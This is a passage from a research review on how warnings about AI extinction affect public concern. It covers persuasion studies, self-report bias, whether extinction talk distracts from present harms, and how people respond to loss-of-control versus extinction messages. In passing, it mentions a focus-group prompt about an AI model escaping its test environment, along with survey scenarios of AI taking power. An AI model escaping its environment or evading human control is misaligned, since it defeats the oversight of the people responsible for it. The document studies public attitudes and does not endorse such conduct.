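One more person had heard nothing about the subject. The pattern is plausible, because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. Familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event, so the pattern doesn't simply reflect different starting estimates. But the fall among experts came from just two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, and hearing several surprising arguments might have made people think they had known less beforehand. Slate Star Codex found only a hint of the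 same pattern. Concern rose by 0.8 points among readers with little familiarity, compared with 0.5 overall, a difference that could easily be chance.

Because the study had no control group, social pressure could account for some of the change, especially since the speaker was also one of the researchers. Some people may also have thought harder about a difficult question the second time. The audience was self-selected, and another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the results from the remaining 89 would overstate how persuasive the talk was.

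Self-selection limits who the result applies to, even if the talk caused all of the change. This audience began with a median estimate of 50%, while the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. A more skeptical audience would have more room to raise its estimates, but might also trust the speaker less.

If people new to the argument change their minds the most, the older tests may overstate how much the same material would change minds today. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many Americans name AI when asked to list three possible causes of human extinction. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 34% in the latest survey, from 2026. Participants came from Prolific, so the figures may not match the whole population, but the increase suggests that far fewer people are now hearing the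 argument for the first time.

### Asking people whether they have changed their minds

The figure of 79% comes from *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study by the AI safety advocate Noah Wilson. Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short readings. These were a report of experts' concerns, an explanation of how AI systems can pursue goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, and a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Eighty participants came from Prolific, and the other 20 were Wilson's friends and family. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, including the questions.

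Wilson asked participants whether the reading had affected how concerned they were about catastrophic AI risks, giving loss of control and extinction as examples. The study did not measure concern before the reading and had no control group, so it relied on these self-reports. Of the participants, 27% said they were slightly more concerned, 31% moderately more and 21% much more, while 19% reported no change and 2% less concern. On a similar question, 81% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. The story about losing control scored highest on both questions, but the differences between the four readings were not statistically significant.

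People are poor judges of how much a message has changed their views. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people asked how their attitude has changed often report their current attitude instead. In a 2017 poll, for instance, 29% of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him, but most of them probably meant that they supported him anyway.

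Graham and Coppock tested this by comparing people's reports of how information affected their views with the results of randomized experiments. One example involved Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Among Democrats, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. But when only a randomly chosen group read about the accusation, it barely changed Democrats' support and lowered Republicans' support by about two points on a seven-point scale. In 12 of 20 such comparisons, people's reports pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment.

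The same thing could easily have happened in Wilson's pilot, where a participant who had worried about AI for years could only say so by ticking "more concerned". The answer options probably made the problem worse, since three of the five were degrees of greater concern and only one was for less. Asking people for their current opinion first reduces the problem. When Graham and Coppock did this, the share reporting any change fell by 10 percentage points.

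SurveyMonkey found a similar gap on a question about worry. After a new COVID variant emerged, 39% of one group said it had made them more concerned about the disease. Another group rated their concern and then guessed what it would have been without the news, and only 17% gave answers that implied an increase. These guesses can be wrong too, but asking for them at least separates how worried people are from how much their worry has changed.

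The size of the bias in Wilson's study is unknown. Graham and Coppock mostly tested partisan topics, and asking for opinions first barely changed political independents' answers. AI divides Americans less sharply than Roy Moore did, so the exaggeration may be smaller. Still, three minutes of reading probably did not make 79% of people more worried, given that an hour with Soares raised the estimates of only 33%. The Harvard survey's wide ranges would have hidden small changes, and its audience already knew more, but the way Wilson asked the question probably explains much of the difference.

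Measuring concern before and after avoids asking people to judge their own change, but they may remember their first answer and adjust the second to fit what they think the researcher wants. Alexander checked for this by giving only half of the Slate Star Codex participants the questions beforehand, and both halves responded similarly to the essays. A randomized control group is still a better method than comparing answers before and after.

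### Which results are about extinction?

Many of these studies asked about AI risk in broad terms, or combined extinction with other outcomes.

| Study | What the main questions asked about | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Fear and hope experiment | Existential risk and, separately, large-scale risk | Yes |
| Hou and colleagues | AI's effect on society, safety testing, loss of control | Yes |
| Slate Star Codex | "AI risk" in general | Yes |
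| Field | Catastrophic risks | Yes |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Extinction alone | No |
| Kestin and Soares, probability | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No |
| Kestin and Soares, priority | Extinction alone | No |
| Wilson | Catastrophic risks, with loss of control and extinction as examples | No |

The questions that most clearly isolate extinction come from studies without a control group. The controlled experiments give better evidence that warnings about AI cause worry, but they often measured worry about something broader than extinction. Most of the messages also described a catastrophe that happens because AI escapes human control, so people who became more worried may have been reacting to the prospect of everyone dying, of losing control, or both.

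## Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

If warnings of extinction make people somewhat more worried about extinction, people may worry less about other problems. Critics of the warnings think they draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and called "narratives about existential risks" fearmongering (Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). They added that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

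Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argued that the real dangers of AI are wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They wrote that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and urged the public and regulators not to be misled. Bender was still making this criticism in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

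These complaints combine three claims about who gets distracted. First, people who read about extinction might come to care less about biased software or lost jobs. Second, news about extinction might displace news about present harms. The ethicists in University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* blame both technology leaders and the reporters who invite them to speak. Third, officials and funders might spend time and money on extinction instead of present harms. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, warned in its *Big tech moves fast DC doesn't* that fear of future harms can distract from what Congress could do now.

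Evidence about one of these claims may tell us little about the others. For example, a voter can be very concerned about both bias and extinction, but a committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for bias.

### Do worries about AI compete?

Some versions of the distraction hypothesis are hard to dispute because they assume that people give extinction all of their attention, which would leave none for anything else. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, for example, told *El País* in 2024 that "putting all the focus" on existential threats takes it away from things that are important now. The harder question is whether giving extinction some attention reduces concern about present harms.

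Price argues for caring about both kinds of risk, since good regulation has to deal with both and decisions made now may limit later choices. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argue for discussing present harms alongside the larger danger. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, suggest that attention to existential risk can increase attention to other risks, because people who think about how AI might cause a catastrophe have to consider many ways it could go wrong.

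People who have one worry about AI tend to have others. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes a US survey that asked about eight possible results of AI development, including losing a job one had trained for, receiving cancer advice from a robot and falling for AI-generated scam calls. The answers were consistent enough for the paper to combine them into a single scale. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions go together and usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.87. With eight questions, that implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between any two of them.

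A positive correlation between worry about extinction and worry about bias weakens the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry, but it doesn't show that raising one worry raises the other. Some people may just be more anxious, or trust technology companies less, and so worry more about everything. Talk of extinction could also reduce concern about present harms without changing the correlation. If a frightening article about extinction lowered everyone's concern about bias by one point, the people most worried about extinction would still tend to be the most worried about bias.

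Concern about present risks is distinct from concern about existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, and found that questions about the two kinds of risk formed separate groups. A message could therefore change concern about one without changing concern about the other, but researchers need an experiment to find out whether it does.

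### How Hoes and Gilardi tested the hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis most directly, in the three headline experiments described earlier. In all three, they preregistered the hypothesis's prediction that people who read about existential risk would rate immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| Study | Date in 2024 | Participants | Main ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
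| Study 1 | February 1 | 3,000 in the US | Capability |
| Study 2 | May 21 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood, impact |
| Study 3 | June 13 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, likelihood, impact |

The researchers balanced each sample for ideology and gender, and nobody took part in more than one study. Across the project they measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI governance and willingness to sign a petition, but they tested the distraction hypothesis mainly on three ratings.

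"Capability" is the rating from Study 1's question about whether AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi split this question in Study 2 into separate questions about likelihood and impact. The original wording also did not distinguish what AI could do from what it will do. A person might be sure that AI could help flood an election with fake videos, but doubt that anyone will use it that way on a scale that matters.

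The results of Studies 1 and 2 were hard to compare because people seemed to treat the three ratings differently. In Study 3, Hoes and Gilardi used all three, and asked about capability on both the original five-point scale and a ten-point one. Respondents also rated every statement about each kind of outcome. In the earlier studies, each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, so the results depended more on which statements people saw.

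### What happened to concern about present harms

The headlines affected people's views of existential risk. Compared with the control group, people who read them rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher in Study 1 and 0.25 points higher in Study 3, on the five-point scale. Both results remained significant after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested. On the ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, with a raw p-value of 0.04 and an adjusted one of 0.25. Without some such effect, the experiment would be a weak test of whether the headlines distract people from present harms, because readers might have ignored them.

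The next table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the effects and p-values reported in the article. Where the article gives a p-value of 0.00, the true value is below 0.005, and the table shows the widest interval consistent with that.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect | Raw p | Adjusted p | Approximate 95% interval |
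|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 | −0.18 to 0.32 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 | −0.71 to −0.13 |
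| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.18 to 0.40 |

Six of the seven effects are increases. After reading about existential risk, people tended to think AI was also slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, and possibly more likely to cause them. Only the result for capability in Study 1 is significant after adjustment, so the evidence that the two concerns rise together is modest, but it is stronger than the evidence that one reduces the other, at least for capability and likelihood.

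Hou and colleagues' experiment provides similar evidence. People who read a packet of warnings about AI catastrophe became more negative about AI's effect on society in general.

The exception in the table is the fall in perceived impact in Study 2, which is also the largest change in that measure. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold, but that is not a good reason to dismiss the result, since 0.049 would have been practically the same evidence. A better reason for doubt is that the fall did not reappear when Hoes and Gilardi asked the impact question again in Study 3.

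A fall in perceived impact may reflect what psychologists call a contrast effect rather than distraction. Someone who has just read five headlines about the end of humanity may rate the significance of biased hiring software as a seven instead of an eight because they are comparing it with something much worse. They might still be just as keen to see the software fixed. In the same study, people also rated immediate harms as more likely, so it is unclear whether their overall concern went up or down.

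The impact ratings in Study 3 are also odd, because respondents rated the potential impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate risks and of AI's benefits. Taken literally, the ratings mean that respondents thought a catastrophe for humanity would be about as significant as biased software or misinformation. More likely, many people used the top of the scale for anything serious, which would make it harder to detect changes in how they compare harms.

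### How much distraction do the results leave room for?

Study 3's result for impact was a rise of 0.11 points with a p-value of 0.45. A p-value of 0.45 corresponds to an effect about 0.76 times its standard error, which gives a standard error of about 0.146 and this 95% interval:

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ −0.18 to 0.40

The interval excludes a fall as large as the 0.42 points in Study 2, but it doesn't exclude a fall of 0.1 or 0.15 on the ten-point scale. A fall of 0.15 would be about half the size of the effect the headlines were designed to have, since they raised ratings of AI's capability for existential harm by 0.31 points on a scale of the same length.

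This interval is wide for a study of 4,800 people. If 1,200 people in each of four groups had answered the impact question, a standard error of 0.146 would require a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, which is implausibly large for ratings of several statements on a scale from 1 to 10. Probably only some of them answered it. Either way, the project's total of 10,800 participants makes its estimate of each effect seem more precise than it was.

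Whether combining Studies 2 and 3 gives significant evidence of a fall depends on Study 2's standard error, for which only an upper limit can be worked out. Study 2's p-value for impact was below 0.005, so its standard error was at most 0.15. Using 0.15, and giving more weight to the more precise study, produces an average fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval for the change from −0.35 to 0.06. If the standard error was 0.12, the interval would exclude zero, and the pooled result would be significant evidence of a small fall.

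But this calculation assumes that both studies measured the same effect. If they did, chance would produce a gap as large as the 0.53 points between their results only about 1% of the time or less. That figure exaggerates the conflict, because picking the two results that disagree most tends to produce a large gap, but it is still a reason not to simply average them. A random-effects calculation, which allows the true effect to vary between studies, gives an interval of about −0.7 to 0.4, which is too wide to settle the question.

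The studies differed in ways that could matter. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each of them rated one statement about immediate harms, while Study 3's American participants rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi have deposited their data, so others could check whether the fall came mainly from the British respondents or from one statement. The exact standard errors would improve the pooled estimate, but they wouldn't explain the disagreement.

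The article's title says that existential risk narratives "do not distract", but the results section reports only that there is no "consistent evidence" that they systematically do, which is a weaker claim. To support the stronger claim, researchers would first have to decide how large a fall would matter, such as 0.1 points, and then show that the whole interval lies above −0.1. Study 3's intervals for impact, for likelihood, and for capability on the ten-point scale do not meet this standard. Its interval for capability on the five-point scale is well above −0.1.

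Hoes and Gilardi also stress that immediate harms remained people's main concern, and the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* leads with this finding. But it doesn't show whether the headlines distracted people from those harms, which only the comparison with the control group can test. If the headlines had, for example, cut the rating of immediate harms from 8 to 6.5 and raised the rating of existential risk from 4 to 5, the distraction would have been large, yet people would still have rated immediate harms higher. In the university's account, Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying that talk of distant dangers doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

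The control group read no headlines, so the experiments measured the effect of reading about extinction on top of what people already knew. Outside an experiment, someone who reads an article about extinction may skip one about wrongful arrests. Comparing the existential-risk group with the immediate-risk group would come closer to measuring the effect of reading one instead of the other. People also answered right after reading five headlines, so the results don't show what years of such coverage would do.

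Ratings may also be poorly suited to detecting distraction, since respondents can give every risk a high score. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes and to rate the importance of other societal issues. Rankings better reflect the idea that attention is limited because participants have to choose, but the article's conclusion about distraction is based on the three sets of ratings.

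#### The opposite effect

Some people who worry about extinction have the reverse complaint, that attention to present harms is the distraction. Bristow and colleagues describe a fear among them that working only on today's algorithmic harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. The original finding doesn't rule out the possibility that talk of bias and job loss makes people less worried about extinction. A message about extinction might remind people of AI's other problems, while a message about biased hiring software might make AI seem like an ordinary technology with ordinary faults.

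The experiments could test whether reading about present harms reduces concern about existential risk, because one group read only about immediate risks. The article plots this group's ratings of existential risk alongside the other groups' but reports effect sizes only for the existential headlines. Until someone estimates the effect from the deposited data, the finding that talk of extinction doesn't distract from present harms should not be generalized to a claim that the two topics never compete.

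### News coverage

For news coverage, the distraction hypothesis needs extinction to take up a fair amount of space. It seems to take up little. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an analysis of news in 27 countries, found existential risks in about 7% of coverage. The figures for North America were:

| Type of risk | Share of North American coverage |
|---|---|
| Societal | 50.9% |
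| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | 14.1% |
| Content safety | 7.6% |
| Existential | 6.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some articles must have raised more than one kind of risk. Extinction's share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers six countries, also found that journalists favored covering tangible harms to society.

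These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that doomsayers are monopolizing the global conversation. But counting articles gives equal weight to a front-page interview with a Nobel laureate and a short item on page 20, and extinction may get more than its share of the front pages. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines that found alarmist coverage of AI often followed existential themes.

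We also can't tell from the counts what journalists would have written about instead. An article on extinction might replace one on algorithmic bias, but it might equally replace one on a new phone, or lead an editor to assign a full-time AI reporter who also covers bias. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis by Grunewald, who found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as existential risk became prominent in 2023. But ChatGPT was increasing interest in AI generally at the time, so searches for present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

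Polls provide similarly rough evidence. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed after the warnings of September 2026. If the warnings had distracted people from everyday harms, that share might have fallen.

### Policymakers' time and money

The critics' most serious charge is that talk of extinction distracts governments and funders from present harms, and survey experiments can't test it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's study is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review contrasts the study with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented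 harms less visible.

Resources for work on AI risk are limited. Bristow and colleagues report complaints that existential risk has drawn money and talent away from work on social harms, and that its advocates have been better at placing allies in influential jobs and attracting students. The other side disputes that this imbalance exists. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* accepts that the existential threat is worth understanding, but argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks.

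Swoboda and colleagues set out the case for distraction step by step. On their reconstruction, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI systems.

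Some critics argue that talk of extinction attracts investment in AI, gives executives more influence over policy and helps companies avoid regulation, and that it therefore distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly every step of this argument. Investment in generative AI did soar, but they think the release of ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. Swoboda and colleagues also think that frightening the public would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation, since frightened voters may demand more of it.

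Swoboda and colleagues' best evidence comes from what politicians did. President Biden's executive order on AI addressed bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialized systems. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit is a better example for the critics, since it emphasized existential risk. They reply that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, much as climate summits focus on warming rather than local air pollution.

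The reply is reasonable, but a government's best AI officials may still have spent months preparing for that summit. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some distraction, though not much. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so their paper doesn't come from a neutral party.

US state committees on AI have shown little sign of preoccupation with extinction. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared their reports with research papers in human-computer interaction and related fields. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers, and overreliance on AI in 27% and 32%. The risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones came up in 48% of the papers and none of the reports.

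Congress does not seem preoccupied with extinction either. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wants laws against catastrophic risk, complained in *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (2025) that a 273-page report by a House task force used the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote. Counting one word is a crude measure, since the report could have discussed such dangers in other terms, but a legislature focused on extinction would be unlikely to produce such a report.

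These examples are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction has taken over policymaking. But they don't show whether such talk distracts from present harms, because the committees never discussed extinction. Better evidence would come from settings where extinction was prominent, such as the hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This supports the critics' concern about who gets to define the problem, though industry witnesses might have dominated hearings on bias just as much.

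According to Brookings, policymakers moved away from existential risk at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. If existential risk had been crowding out present harms, present harms should then have received more attention. In Congress, at least, the attention seems to have gone to other issues. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the race with China had become lawmakers' main concern about AI, and whether to restrain state regulation had become a major fight. That is one think tank's impression and not a measurement, but it suggests that these issues may draw more attention away from present harms than extinction does.

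More recently, lawmakers have pursued extinction risk and present harms at the same time. At a House roundtable in April 2026, members raised chatbots' access to sensitive government data and AI-generated pornography of real people in the same session as fears of destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes a nearly 270-page draft law on the most advanced models alongside the GUARD Act, which would make chatbots verify users' ages. It also reports 1,346 AI bills in 48 states this year. Introducing a bill takes little effort, however, and the two subjects are more likely to compete over which bills get hearings, staff and votes.

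There is even less evidence about funding. Swoboda and colleagues cite Grunewald's finding that organizations working on AI ethics kept receiving grants after existential risk became prominent. This rules out a sudden collapse in their funding, but they might have received more if donors had never heard of extinction risk. Researchers could test this better by following the same funders over several years and checking whether those that began funding existential risk work cut their grants for present harms more than those that did not.

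## Do people respond differently to loss of control than to extinction?

More Americans expect AI to escape human control than expect it to destroy humanity. But we don't know which prospect is the more effective warning, because no published experiment seems to have told one randomly assigned group that humans will survive but lose control, and another that they will die out.

The comparison matters most to people who expect an AI takeover but think many would survive it. Greenblatt, for instance, puts the chance of literal extinction at only about 25% if misaligned AI seizes power, so "everyone dies" would overstate that view. A warning that people will permanently lose power would be more accurate, but it might be easier to dismiss. MIRI does expect everyone to die, so the milder warning would understate its view, though fewer people may believe the stronger one.

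### How many people expect each outcome

The closest comparison in a poll is Yahoo/YouGov (2025), which asked 1,770 US adults in late October 2025 how likely five predictions about AI were to come true at some point.

| Prediction (paraphrased) | Very or somewhat likely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% | 22% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 63% | 25% |
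| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% | 22% |
| AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 60% | 15% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% | 20% |

The ten-point gap between losing control and destruction is too large to be chance. The poll's margin of error is 3.1 points for a single figure and at most about six points for the gap. Because the same people rated both predictions, at least 10% of them thought that humans would probably lose control of AI but that AI would probably not destroy humanity. The share could be as high as 47%, depending on how many people thought both outcomes were likely.

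Since everyone rated both predictions, the poll compares two beliefs rather than the effects of two messages. People may find loss of control more likely than extinction but be less alarmed by a warning about it.

The answers also seem somewhat inconsistent. At least 24% of respondents must have said both that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and that it would probably become too intellectually advanced to control, which are hard to reconcile. In the question just before, only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6% thought AI would probably destroy humanity without expecting its effect to be mostly negative. The results show no "not sure" answers for the five predictions, so people without an opinion probably had to guess. But a general habit of calling things likely would have raised all five figures, so it doesn't explain why the figure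 for destruction was the lowest.

Whether a statement predicts that humans will lose control or keep it may matter more. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in the 2023 AIMS survey, 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 57.2% agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". At most 42.8% therefore expected humans to lose control, fewer than expected extinction. This reverses the order in the Yahoo/YouGov poll. One reason may be the tendency to agree with any statement, which would raise measured belief in loss of control when the statement predicts it and lower it when the statement predicts that humans will stay in control.

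### Rating the two outcomes separately

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, distinguished loss of control from extinction more carefully. In October 2023 they asked 396 registered US voters and about 120 AI experts to rate 18 possible harms from advanced AI, presented in random order. Respondents used sliders to rate each harm's likelihood within "the next decade or two" and its impact on society, from negligible to catastrophic.

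Three of the 18 were existential risks. In the "dystopia" scenario, AI overtakes the world's governments and imposes rule that most people find unacceptable. In another, civilization collapses into anarchy, and in the last, humanity goes extinct. Voters and experts both rated these three as much less likely than economic and ethical harms, such as job losses and weaker privacy, but as having a larger impact. Voters rated the existential risks as more likely than experts did.

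This suggests that people believe a claim less as its severity increases, at least when they compare everyday harms with catastrophes. It doesn't show that they find extinction less believable than dystopia, because the article's statistical tests group the three existential risks together. Voters' impact ratings for AI rule and for extinction were correlated (0.66), but that doesn't show which they rated higher. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have published their data, so others could compare the two scenarios directly.

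Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the dystopia question gave examples, including constant surveillance, extreme poverty and a ban on religion, while the extinction question was a single sentence that didn't explain how extinction might happen. Examples can make a scenario easier to picture and so seem more likely. These examples also made the dystopia much grimmer than disempowerment has to be. The voter sample was also small. After weighting, it was only about as informative as a random sample of 140 people.

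### Arguments about loss of control

The 2024 AI Impacts survey tested how arguments affect people's beliefs about AI risk. In its main round, 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. Two arguments had "loss of control" in their titles. One was that AI would speed up events until people could no longer steer them, and the other was that people would hand most decisions to AI because it would make better decisions.

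The average estimate rose by about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points, from a starting average of 24%. After reading, 20% of participants gave a higher estimate, 15% a lower one and 65% the same one. AI Impacts ranked the arguments roughly as follows:

| Effect on estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Largest rise | People empowered by AI make choices that others find catastrophic; AI speeds up dangerous technologies; loss of control through speed |
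| Smaller rise | AI dominates humans as a "second species"; capable AI agents pursue harmful goals; loss of control through handing over decisions |
| Weakest | AI's inner workings are opaque; AI's impacts will be large; AI intensifies competition; the dummy argument about music; expert opinion |

The two arguments about loss of control fell into different groups in the ranking, so the phrase itself doesn't seem to have determined how well an argument did. But only about 45 people read each argument. At the average rates, roughly nine of them raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so a few different answers could have moved an argument from one group to another.

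The survey also can't show whether loss of control persuades people better than extinction does. In the wording AI Impacts published, most of the arguments end with a future that is bad or catastrophic for humans, without specifying that everyone dies. Only the argument from expert opinion mentioned extinction, and it did worst of all. A reader of the results suggested a better explanation for this than the mention of extinction. The argument cited experts who put the risk at around 5%, well below the average participant's estimate, so deferring to them would have meant giving a lower number.

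AI Impacts acknowledges other weaknesses, calling the survey "small and scrappy" and saying it did no careful error checking. People's estimates changed more in both directions when they answered with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

Counterarguments had a more striking effect. In the first round, when AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. One objection to the "second species" argument is that powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out. This casts doubt on extinction but hardly on disempowerment. Because the survey asked about both at once, a participant could have found the objection convincing and kept the same estimate.

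Some randomized evidence comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the source Kestin and Soares adapted for their merged question about extinction or disempowerment. One version of the survey's question asked about "human inability to control" advanced AI, and another asked about "future AI advances". The median answer was 10% for the first version and 5% for the second, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

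The question about uncontrollable AI drew the higher estimate even though it is narrower, since any catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AI is also caused by advances in AI. Mentioning loss of control may have reminded researchers of a specific way AI could go wrong, much as naming nuclear weapons made YouGov's respondents more worried about the end of humanity. Loss of control may therefore work better as an explanation of how a catastrophe could happen than as a substitute for mentioning one. But this is one result, from specialists who already knew what the phrase meant.

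### Who people think would be in control

"Losing control of AI" doesn't specify who or what would have control instead. AI researchers usually mean that nobody would, but members of the public might picture the wrong people controlling it, such as a technology company that answers to no one, a government that watches its citizens, or an employer whose software sets workers' shifts.

People often seem to worry more about humans using AI to control others than about AI itself taking control. *Study Report*, by Travis M., gives the full ranking of the 16 concerns in Clearer Thinking's survey, which 403 Americans answered in October 2025. Authoritarian control through AI came third, concentration of power fifth, and "ceding of more and more control to AIs" seventh. Superintelligence, which the survey defined as AI that far surpasses humans and gains the power to shape civilization, came 13th.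 The gap between authoritarian control and the two items about AI itself is robust, but many of the other differences in the ranking could be chance.

Even the item about ceding control was ambiguous. Its longer description said that people could lose control over their lives and the future, but its examples were software that chooses advertisements and algorithms that pick the next video on YouTube or TikTok. A respondent who only wanted to spend less time on their phone could have said they were extremely concerned.

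Other surveys had similar results. Quinnipiac found that more people worried about human misuse of AI than about autonomous agents. In open-ended interviews by YouGov, misuse of AI was the most emotionally charged topic. One woman said she did not trust the companies that own AI to make decisions "not influenced by profits". In the AI Impacts survey, the two arguments that raised estimates the most were about what people would do with AI.

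Campaigners therefore should not assume that a voter who agrees that "we're losing control of AI" is worried about the AI systems themselves. A voter worried about powerful companies may want to break them up or tax them, which would do little about a system that no company could stop. This ambiguity may help build a broad coalition, but it is a problem for researchers, because a message about loss of control could raise concern by reminding people of something they already disliked.

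Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by describing what happens. Hou and colleagues, for example, asked whether humans might become unable to turn AI off. The Yahoo/YouGov item is also fairly clear, because it refers to AI that "humans" can't control. Engagious's focus group script listed three future dangers separately: people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using AI to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself. After hearing about the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, participants brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, so they evidently understood that the machine was the danger. But the script had mentioned Hollywood, which may have prompted the comparison.

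### Is the milder claim more believable or less alarming?

There are good reasons to expect people to find loss of control more believable than extinction. An AI takeover that kills everyone is also a loss of control, so loss of control is at least as likely as extinction by takeover. Some people also reject extinction specifically. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 31% of a new sample disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Of those, 23% wrote that AI would not cause extinction, though some of them still saw other dangers. One thought the greater threat was "governments around the world using the tech on their own people".

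But these objectors made up only about 7% of the whole sample, and some of them would probably reject a takeover too. Others, about 9% of those who disagreed, wrote that AI would remain under human control, and one couldn't see why people wouldn't just shut the computer off. Replacing "extinction" with "loss of control" would not persuade them, and it would do little to persuade the 22% who wrote that AI was not a threat yet. Rethink Priorities suggests that more severe warnings may be less plausible, but says it is unclear how messages about extinction compare with messages about severe harm in general.

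People might instead find loss of control less alarming than extinction. Death is easy to understand and clearly bad, whereas some people might not mind capable machines making more decisions. Many already feel they have little say in how their country is run, so a future in which AI makes the decisions may not seem very different to them.

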